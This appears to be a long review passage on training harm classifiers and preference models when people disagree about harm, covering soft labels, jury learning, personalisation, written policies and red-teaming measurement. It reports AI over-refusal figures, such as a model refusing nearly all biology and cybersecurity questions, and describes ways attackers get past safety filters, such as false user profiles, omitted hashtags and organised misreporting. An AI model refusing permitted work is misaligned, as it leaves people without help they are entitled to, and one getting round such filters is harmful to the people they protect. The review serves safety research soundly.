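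Hard labels may be partly to blame. If an attack makes a horse look somewhat like a dog, the loss is still lowest when the network is completely confident in "horse". The network can reach that confidence on the training images by memorising them. In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced 40% of the training labels with random ones. The network trained on hard labels eventually fitted almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones.

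Both teams soften the labels with the network's own predictions. Wu and colleagues keep a second network whose settings are a running average of the first one's past settings. They mix its prediction for each image with the hard label to make the new target. Early in training, when the averaged network still predicts poorly, they flatten its predictions to nearly uniform. Later they flatten the predictions less and give them more weight. The original label always has the highest probability in the mixture.

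Yu and colleagues compare a similar method with hard labels and label smoothing. Their tests include 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, one of which doesn't need gradients. The table gives each network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Labels in adversarial training | PGD, best point | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
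| Hard | 50.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Smoothed | 53.7% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Softened by the network | 56.4% | 51.2% | 50.2% |

The ten-point gain in the last column is larger than the practical benefit, because a developer who uses hard labels can stop training at the best point. The gain is then 3.5 points under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues found a smaller gain of 1.6 points, from 48.8% to 50.4%. These gains are modest, but unlike those of Peterson and colleagues, they remain under a strong attack.

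Smoothing looks less useful against stronger attacks, gaining three points under PGD but less than one under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues warn that heavy smoothing can cause gradient masking, where the gradients stop pointing towards successful attacks. The network then looks robust to attacks that follow gradients but fails against others. Too much softening also destroys useful information. When Yu and colleagues raised the weight of the network's own predictions in the target from 20% to 80%, accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% to 48.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 69.1%.

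None of these labels drew on human disagreement. The original label always ranks highest in Wu and colleagues' method, so their targets couldn't represent an item whose official label is a minority view, as in the DICES conversations where experts and the crowd disagreed. Labels from models can also be poor imitations of human labels, although Wu and colleagues say that their method mimics human annotators. Pavlovic and colleagues also studied artificial digits that were designed to be ambiguous and came with soft labels from a model. For about a third of these images, the most common answer from people differed from the model's.

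There is some reason to expect human labels to work at least as well. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Paleka and Sanyal, which found that annotators' real mistakes reduce robustness less than the same amount of random error. But neither team trained on people's votes. CIFAR-10H would be awkward to use for this because it covers only CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and adversarial training usually uses the 50,000 training images.

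### Predicting disagreement about text

Smoothing needs no extra labels, so collecting dozens per item is worthwhile only if they provide something that smoothing can't. Kohli (2026) tested whether they do in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the same language model on hard labels, on soft labels and on labels smoothed at five strengths.

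One of Kohli's measures is the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of people's labels, which is high if the model is most uncertain about the items people dispute most. Soft labels gave a correlation of 0.64. Hard labels gave 0.49, and no amount of smoothing raised it above 0.49. Accuracy hardly differed (77.8% for soft labels and 76.9% for hard ones), so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

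A second measure, KL divergence, is the soft-label loss minus its minimum. In the 60/40 example, a prediction of 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.98 − 0.67, or 0.31, and a prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of 0. Kohli split the test items into three groups by how much people disagreed. Lower numbers in the table mean predictions were closer to people's labels.

| Training labels | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
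| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing beats soft labels on the most disputed items, but only because it lowers the model's confidence on every item. On the least disputed items, its error is more than twice that of soft labels. A harm classifier trained this way would make suitably uncertain predictions about the pizza headline, but its predictions about plain bomb-making instructions would be uncertain too.

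Kohli then reduced the number of raters per item to see how much of the improvement over hard labels remained, and repeated the experiment on the larger DICES sample of chatbot conversations. In the table, "match" is the improvement in KL divergence and "ranking" is the improvement in entropy correlation.

| Raters per item | ChaosNLI, match | ChaosNLI, ranking | DICES, match | DICES, ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
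| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

(For ChaosNLI, 100% is the improvement with all 100 raters. For DICES, it is the improvement with 58, which raised the entropy correlation from 0.44 to 0.77.)

Three raters are enough for most of the improvement in match because the model learns from many items, and errors in individual labels partly cancel out. Ranking items by disagreement takes more raters because small panels often miss disagreement. If 40% of people object to a reply, three random raters will be unanimous $0.6^3 + 0.4^3$, or 28%, of the time. The usual panels of three to five people are therefore better for learning roughly how much people disagree than for learning which items they disagree about.

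Kohli calls the DICES result exploratory. The sample is small, and the experiment differs from the main one in several ways besides its subject. Both experiments used fairly small text classifiers, and the results may differ for the large language models now often used as judges.

The entropy correlation shouldn't be used alone to choose a safety filter, because entropy is the same for a reply that 80% of people call harmful as for one that 80% call safe. A classifier could get the majority view wrong every time and still have a perfect correlation. That isn't what happened here, since Kohli's soft-label models also did better on KL divergence, which does penalise such mistakes.

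Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. They asked 18 lawyers to compare pairs of predictions about which areas of law a client's problem involved. The entropy correlation was the only measure in the study with no statistically significant relationship to the lawyers' preferences. However, the lawyers were choosing the more accurate prediction. They weren't asked which problems their colleagues would disagree about, which is what Kohli's measure is meant to assess.

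In their main experiment, Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Two of the simplest methods, soft labels and repeated labelling, did best overall. Each beat majority-vote training in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure.

Soft labels did less well on the three datasets related to harm, which cover hate speech, offensiveness and misogyny. With each method, they won 22 of 30 comparisons on those datasets and 46 of 48 on the others. But two of the three datasets have only about 1,000 items each, and most of the failures of soft labels were on measures that score the model against the majority vote, which favors majority-vote training. So the difference may have little to do with harm as a subject.

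One method that ranked near the bottom resembles worst-case training, but takes the worst case over people instead of inputs. At each step, it trains on whichever rater's label gives the highest loss. For an item with any disagreement, the loss is the larger of $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.5$. The method therefore pushes the classifier towards 0.5 whether one rater in a hundred objected or half of them did. This discards the size of the minority, which is the main information that a soft label adds.

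### Has anyone attacked a harm classifier trained this way?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one harm classifier on people's soft labels and another on their majority votes, then compares how well the two withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. None of the measures used by Kohli or by Kurniawan and colleagues involve an attacker. Some studies come close, but their titles can suggest more than their experiments cover.

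Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, use "robust" to mean that a classifier works across different kinds of ordinary text. They grouped test items by topic and correct label, and reported accuracy on the group where the classifier was least accurate. Each training item had three labels from people and three from language models.

| Training labels | Replies, average | Replies, worst group | Questions, average | Questions, worst group |
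| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 79.2% | 59.6% | 73.8% | 66.6% |
| Plain soft labels | 85.5% | 62.6% | 74.8% | 67.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 69.4% |

Plain soft labels raised the average score on replies, but their gains on the worst-performing groups were smaller than the variation between training runs. Cheng and colleagues' method did much better on replies. It uses 1,000 examples with known correct labels to learn how much weight to give each annotator on each item, prioritizing the worst-performing group, so it is closer to searching for one true label than to preserving disagreement. In their opening example, a chatbot explains how people reach the dark web and warns about the risks. One annotator calls the reply toxic and another doesn't. The researchers treat "toxic" as the correct label, so a better score on this item means agreeing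 with their choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) did run a test with attacks in *Distributional Preference Learning*, but on preference models, which developers use to train chatbots. These models score replies according to what people prefer. The researchers used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard preference model has to fit one score per reply to both sets of choices. Their version predicts a range of possible scores, which is wide when the two goals conflict, as when a chatbot gives detailed help with something dangerous.

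*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of test and defines the jailbreak rate as the share of attack prompts for which the preference model scores the harmful reply above the safe one. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a rate of 25.1% for the standard model. Two versions that predicted a range of scores but still ranked replies by their average did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Their rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% only when the researchers ranked replies cautiously, by the low end of the range.

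This suggests that information about disagreement helps only if the system acts on it. A harm classifier could do this with a low threshold, blocking a reply when a sizeable minority is likely to object, but that would also block more replies that most people consider fine. The experiment is limited because the conflict in its data was between two sets of instructions, not between people who disagreed about harm. The jailbreak rate was also calculated by comparing existing replies, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker searched for a harmful reply with a high score even at the low end.

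### Why better calibration may not stop attackers

Most of the benefits of soft labels concern calibration, which is a property of averages. Suppose a perfectly calibrated filter blocks every reply to which it assigns more than a 50% chance of being harmful. Of 100,000 replies that it scores at 1%, about 1,000 will be harmful, and the filter will let them all through. An ordinary user will rarely see one. But an attacker who learns how to produce one of those 1,000 can do so every time, even though the filter's probabilities are correct.

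Attackers can also write text unlike anything in the data that developers used to check calibration. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that a toxicity classifier correctly classified 94.88% of ordinary comments and 0.00% of adversarial ones. The zero may mean that the test used only texts already known to fool the classifier. On another dataset, adding adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy on such texts by 45 to 59 points, far more than anyone has reported for soft labels. Soft labels record what people thought of the original texts, so by themselves they give a classifier no information about altered ones.

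Improving calibration might improve robustness, but the evidence for this is only a correlation. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that adversarially trained networks tend to be better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that attackers succeed more easily on inputs where a network is poorly calibrated. This correlation could exist because adversarial training improves both calibration and robustness. A network can also have one without the other. Yu and colleagues say that their more robust network is still not well calibrated, while Peterson and colleagues' soft-label networks had more sensible probabilities but almost no accuracy under PGD.

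Soft labels could make contested items easier to attack. We can measure a filter's margin of safety in log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the classifier's probability that a reply is harmful. Log-odds are zero at the 50% threshold. A hard-label classifier that gives the 60/40 reply a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. A soft-label classifier that correctly gives it 0.6 has log-odds of 0.4, so an attacker has to move its score less than a tenth as far to get the reply through. This doesn't prove that the attack is easier, because a classifier trained to be certain may also react more sharply to small changes in the text. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would raise the soft-label classifier's margin on this reply from 0.4 to about 1.25, but replies that 40% of people condemn would have a margin of only 0.4.

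## Whose judgement should a robust model satisfy?

A classifier may correctly predict that 40% of people will object to a reply, but somebody still has to decide whether that is too many and whether everyone's objection should count equally. Developers can decide this in several ways, which sometimes lead to different decisions about the same request.

The PluriHarms question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents might come from a nurse or from a person in danger. The last column below repeats the invented shares of people who call each response harmful. Suppose that a fifth of these people have personal experience of self-harm and object to every response more often than the others do.

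| Response | No experience (80%) | Experience (20%) | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 35% | 85% | 45% |
| General information and a helpline | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Refusal | 10% | 35% | 15% |

The split is invented too, and real people with such experience might find the direct answer less objectionable than others do.

### Majority rule

All three responses pass under majority rule because no more than half of the population objects to any of them. A model trained to be as helpful as possible would probably give the direct answer, even though 85% of the people with experience of self-harm call it harmful. Majority rule requires few resources and keeps refusals rare, but it can override a small group's objections every time.

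Developers often end up with something like majority rule without choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, a chatbot learns to write replies that score well with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different tastes in style, and varied the size of the groups.

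| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward model was already no better than guessing, which would predict half of the choices correctly, for a minority that made up a third of the people. However, GPT-4 simulated the people in this experiment, and real groups probably disagree less neatly.

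Changing the training method doesn't necessarily help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares classifiers trained on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. None of these methods recovered accuracy on posts at the border between hateful and merely offensive. When two annotators chose different labels for such a post, they still highlighted substantially overlapping words as evidence 73% of the time, so they apparently noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hateful.

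### Why averaging hides conflict

Comparisons show which reply a person prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, a standard reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The direct answer to the self-harm question might appeal slightly more to 80% of people but seriously harm the other 20%. Comparisons would show the 80–20 split but not the severity of the harm.

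| Response | Benefit to the 80% | Benefit to the 20% | Average benefit | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 3 | −20 | −1.6 | 80% |
| General information and a helpline | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 10% |

The reward model would rank the direct answer first, although it has the lowest average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to mention these grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

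People can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the split were 60 to 40 instead of 80 to 20, the helpline response would win 70% of its comparisons and the direct answer 60%. But if the 60% who prefer the direct answer falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the helpline response, the helpline response would drop to 40% and the direct answer would come first. An organised group of annotators could therefore change the standard a model is judged by without attacking the model.

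Siththaranjan and colleagues' answer is distributional preference learning, the method from the previous section that predicts a range of scores for each reply. It made jailbreaks less likely only when the researchers ranked replies by the low end of that range. They used the first percentile, so a minority of just over 1% could cause a reply to be ranked low.

The full results also show what this caution cost in helpfulness.

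| Preference model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious ranking roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate but was two points less accurate at predicting which reply people found more helpful. The model trained only on harmlessness had an even lower jailbreak rate but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The helpfulness test used harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often cautious ranking would favor a refusal on a contested request. The experiment also involved a conflict between two sets of instructions rather than a disagreement between people.

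### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who knows which groups matter can try to protect whichever one the model serves worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta).$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the data from group $g$. The formula resembles the robust risk of Mądry and colleagues, but it takes the maximum over groups instead of over changes to an input. If the loss is the share of a group that objects, the maximum is 85% for the direct answer to the self-harm question, 35% for the refusal and 10% for the helpline response, so the developer should choose the helpline response.

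Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on cases where models learn a misleading shortcut. In one dataset, most waterbirds appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed one on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% here and had almost no effect on two other datasets. The networks had fitted nearly all of their training examples, so no group had much loss left to reduce. When the researchers also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs reached 86.0%. Across the three datasets, average accuracy with group DRO and early stopping was only 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary training stopped early.

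The trade-off may not stay this small when people disagree about harm. A duck on land is still a duck, so one network can classify every group of photographs correctly, but groups of people can give the same reply different labels. If a classifier were trained only on the direct answer, with 85% of one group and 35% of the other calling it harmful, group DRO would push its probability of "harmful" to 0.5, just as training on each item's highest-loss label does. Group DRO also averages each group's loss over all its items before taking the maximum, so a model can contradict a group's labels on the few items that group cares about most and still have a low loss for that group.

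MaxMin-RLHF applies the same idea to chatbots. Chakraborty and colleagues sort people into groups according to their choices, using a version of the EM algorithm, and train a separate reward model for each group. At each training step they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the chatbot to please it. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \Big[ \min_{u} \, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r_u(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big],$$

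where $\pi$ is the chatbot, $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, and the last term penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour.

In a test on one pair of conflicting preferences, GPT-4 chose the MaxMin chatbot's answers over the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's preferences and 60.0% when judging by the second's. For a chatbot trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one mix of the two groups, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. MaxMin helped the second group, the minority, without clearly hurting the majority. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

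Some of these preferences were easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But a reply cannot both name the objects used in self-harm and leave them out.

Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups. A reward model trained on people's choices between replies learns only the differences in the replies' scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit that group's choices equally well, but might change which group counts as worst off.

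The choice of groups matters even more. Protecting the worst-off group may lead to a refusal if people who think any discussion of self-harm is dangerous form a group. It may lead to a direct answer if nurses form a group and their loss includes unhelpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Without some test of which groups have a reasonable claim, protecting the worst-off group comes close to the any-objection rule, under which some requests have no acceptable response.

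### Choosing a jury

With jury learning, developers choose explicitly whose opinions count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each annotator in a dataset of online comments would rate a new comment. A developer sets the makeup of a twelve-person jury by specifying, for example, how many jurors should be women, Black or conservative. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts each juror's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4. It then averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. A comment counts as toxic if this median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic").

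Suppose jurors simply vote on the direct answer to the self-harm question. If two of the twelve seats are reserved for people who have experience of self-harm, about 43% of the jury will object on average. With four seats, about 52% will, so changing two jurors is enough to reverse the verdict. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that searches for the smallest such change, to show how much a decision depends on who is on the jury.

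The predictions were fairly accurate. The average error for an individual was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version that used only people's groups. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the 16 usable designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from those of the standard classifier. Pairs of annotators disagreed about the comments with changed verdicts 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

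Some of the 13.6% probably comes from the new model rather than the new juries. The jury system predicted the original annotators' average rating better than the standard classifier did, so its verdicts would sometimes have differed from the classifier's even with a jury that resembled the original annotators. The study shows that the choice of jury can matter, but it doesn't establish which jury is right or whether the changed verdicts are better.

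Jury learning requires developers to collect personal details from annotators, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover those details. A developer can also pick a biased jury, or blame the jury for the company's own decision. The researchers recommend publishing the make-up of any jury in use. They also suggest changing the jury to suit the topic. In their example, a comment containing a particular hashtag gets six female jurors. An attacker could therefore leave out the hashtag to get the default jury instead.

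A jury can increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on who sits on it. Moderators who gave jury seats to people targeted by abusive comments often expected more comments to count as toxic. Adding nurses to the jury for the self-harm question might instead lead it to judge fewer responses harmful.

### Letting each user decide

A personalised model can apply a different standard to each user, so it doesn't need a single verdict. Li and colleagues tested how well models can learn these standards. For each of the 100 people in PluriHarms, they gave a language model that person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the person's ratings of 50 other prompts. They gave a comparison version average ratings instead.

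| Model | Average error, personal ratings | Average error, average ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 points | 25.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 19.5 points | 25.6 points |

Personal examples reduced the error by about 23%, to almost 20 points on the 100-point scale. A written summary of a person's values helped less, with an error of 23.3 points for GPT-4.1. Part of the gain from examples may come from learning how high a person's ratings tend to be. The remaining error is still large, and few users would rate 100 prompts before they start using a model.

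Personalisation could reduce over-refusal, because a nurse who finds clinical questions harmless could get a direct answer while a more cautious user gets the helpline response. But an attacker could falsely claim to be a nurse or to hold permissive views. If attackers can choose their own profile, the worst case covers every profile as well as every prompt, and the system is only as strict as its most permissive profile. Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of false profiles, since their raters had no reason to lie.

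One defence is to let profiles make the model stricter but never more permissive. An attacker would then gain nothing from lying, but the nurse wouldn't gain anything either. Another defence is to verify the user's profession, which takes time and requires users to give up some privacy.

A user's own standards matter most when only that user bears the consequences, such as when choosing how much swearing to read. A bomb-maker's opinion of bomb-making instructions should not count, because the bombs would hurt other people. Self-harm is a difficult case because the person at risk may be the user, and someone in a crisis may sincerely hold a permissive view of such content.

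### Following a written policy

A written policy replaces a count of opinions with a rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, describes how the company's models should behave. It includes a "chain of command" for ranking conflicting instructions and red-line principles based on human safety and human rights. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

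Some safety classifiers now take the policy as part of their input, so developers can change the harm criterion without training a new classifier. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that takes a request, a reply and a custom policy written in ordinary language. It returns a verdict and the categories violated, and can output its reasoning first. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another that lets users adjust the criteria for built-in categories such as mental health. A hospital could permit direct answers to the self-harm question while a homework service for children prohibited them. Because the operator writes the policy, an attacker can't relax it by claiming to hold different views.

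The wording still needs interpretation. *CourtGuard* (2026) gave another such classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy against content that "enables" or "encourages" various crimes. If a similar rule covered self-harm, readers could disagree about whether a list of objects from published research enables it.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how much such readings differ. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as one for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole OpenAI policy and judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement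 came from different readings of the policy's principles.

The judges' disagreements had a large effect on the results. For requests on which the five models' replies differed most, all five broke the policy 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to find a violation, and 49.4% of the time if one judge was enough. A developer who replaces a vote on harm with a written policy may therefore still need a rule for combining the judgements of those who interpret it. These requests were meant to expose conflicts, so ordinary ones would probably cause less disagreement.

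People and models can read a policy differently too. *SpecEval* (2025) reports a kappa of only 0.152 between one human annotator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a single annotator, it is impossible to tell whether the human's or the model's reading was unusual.

Models may apply a rule more consistently if they are told how to read it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows this idea from law and instructs models to read rules broadly or narrowly. For five rules, including one about showing "caution and conservative judgment", the models' verdicts tended to vary most without such an instruction. The policy's author still has to choose between the two readings. A broad reading of "enables" would probably prohibit the direct answer about self-harm, while a narrow one would probably allow it.

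### The cost of refusing too much

Any of these methods can lead to over-refusal if the developer sets a strict enough standard. On everyday requests, refusals are now fairly rare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real prompts. Some of those refusals may have been justified. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that current models have nearly solved the older tests for over-refusal.

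Models differ much more on requests near a dangerous subject. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for different proteins, such as a human protein, one from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Across models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

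The strictest models weren't necessarily the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the share of risky cases a test catches minus the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and the model was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

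This score depends on a harm criterion too. The benchmark assigns risk levels using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. But a protein that binds to a toxin might lead to an antidote, so a model that helps with the prompts rated riskiest isn't necessarily failing.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept over-refusal to make attacks harder. In the system card it published with Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. Its classifiers therefore block some harmless or borderline uses, though they make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. The earlier mistakes were common in some fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

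A model can be too strict about one subject and too lax about another, so an overall refusal rate isn't very informative. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. Anthropic says it largely fixed this by changing the instructions in its own app.

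Measuring over-refusal also requires a judge. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three researchers used written guidelines to label 50 replies as refusals or not. All three agreed on only 39 replies, and pairs of them agreed on 82% to 90%. Judges could easily disagree about a reply to the self-harm question that gives general information and a helpline number, because it answers part of the question but doesn't name the objects.

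### One standard for severe harms

A developer can use different methods for different kinds of harm. Under one proposal, a common standard would apply to severe harms, such as help with mass killing, while standards for other harms could vary through juries, profiles or the policies of individual services. No user or operator could switch off the common standard.

The case for a common standard is strong where most people agree and the victims would be third parties. The standard would overrule few reasonable views, and an attacker couldn't get around it by claiming to hold different views. OpenAI's red lines are based on similar reasoning, with fixed principles for the most serious matters and more freedom elsewhere. Variation is easier to defend for rude jokes or medical tone, where a wrong decision usually does less damage and people in different places have good reasons to want different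 things.

Somebody still has to decide which harms are severe, and people can dispute that decision. Even in PluriHarms, the weight people gave to harm to children varied slightly with their race, sexual orientation and politics. Agreement on a principle doesn't settle particular cases either. The companies whose models Weidener and colleagues tested would presumably all oppose helping someone make a biological weapon, yet their models' refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. A company could also keep adding subjects to the common standard until it left little room for variation.

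This objection is a good reason to keep the common standard short, publish it and let outsiders challenge it, but not to do without one. Without a common standard, an attacker could get as much help as the most permissive service or profile allows. Disputes about borderline cases also don't mean that the clearest cases are in doubt.

It may help to define the standard by what a reply would enable someone to do, rather than by its subject. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. Models no longer refused in 263 cases, so current models already seem to treat explanations differently from usable help. But an explanation can also help an attacker, and somebody would have to decide how much detail turns it into instructions.

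The self-harm question is hard to place even with that distinction. It asks for a fact from published research, which suggests it belongs outside the common standard. But the list of objects could be as dangerous as instructions to a person in danger, and the wording of the request doesn't show who is asking. A developer could give everyone the helpline response by default and offer direct answers through services for verified health workers. That would protect more people at risk, but a nurse or student without access to such a service would have to look elsewhere for published information.

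## How should robustness be tested and reported when harm is contested?

Researchers who attack models as part of their work often find it hard to say whether an attack succeeded. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who had built or reused datasets for red teaming. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews reflect academic practice better than practice at AI companies.

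### How testers decide now

Two participants couldn't decide whether a model violates copyright by reciting an Ed Sheeran song. Another, who was working abroad, was unsure about questions on smoking cannabis because the two countries had different laws. Some replies begin with a refusal and then give the harmful content.

People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm, but one participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark after disagreeing with their labels.

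Most participants used classifiers or language models to judge outputs because they had too many to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Another combined three automated judges, hoping to reduce the effect of their inconsistencies, but noticed that a judge could score the same prompt differently each time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that language models' scores varied a lot from run to run in several text-generation tasks.

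Participants generally trusted people's judgement more than models', but only eight reported any human checks. Most had no particular criteria for choosing annotators. One described their annotators as well educated and good at English, but these qualities are weak evidence of which harms the annotators would notice.

### What better reporting can fix

Wan and colleagues recommend that testers state their harm criterion, including whether a model fails whenever it does what the attacker asked or only when its output could cause harm. This wouldn't make the two readers of the pizza headline agree, but both would know what the score measures.

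They also want testers to publish the judge's instructions, the model version and the cutoff. The cutoff mattered a great deal for the 1-to-5 judge described earlier, but a judge that scored outputs from 0 to 10 gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried. Its scores were mostly 0 or 10, so moving the cutoff reclassified few outputs. Testers can't know in advance which kind of judge they have, so they should try several cutoffs.

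Researchers should also consider reporting results from more than one judge. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on which attack was stronger but not on which model was safer, so a careful researcher would have drawn a conclusion only about the attacks. Agreement is weaker evidence if the judges miss the same harms, like the two tools that overlooked politely worded harms to disabled people.

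Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. They mention a judge that flagged replies containing nothing but markers for unknown or finished text. An attack that often produces such replies would look more successful than it is. Once testers know the error rates, they can solve the earlier error formula for the true failure rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

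For the earlier judge, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, this correction turns a measured failure rate of 3.9% back into about 1%. But when failures are rare, a small labelled sample isn't enough to correct the rate precisely, though it can still reveal a bad judge. If the testers estimated the false positive rate from 200 safe outputs, its 95% interval would run from about 1% to 6%, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 3.3%.

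Chouldechova and colleagues also ask testers to define what they are estimating, including how many tries the attacker gets. They sent unaltered harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply judged harmful. The best published attack on that model had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of an attack's apparent success can come from repetition. Testers should therefore publish the rate for unaltered requests, using the same number of tries. They should also keep detailed logs, because other researchers usually can't recalculate a score from the published total.

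These rules apply to rates. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, people also use red teaming to show that a failure is possible, and one clear example is enough for that.

### Checking a judge when several labels are defensible

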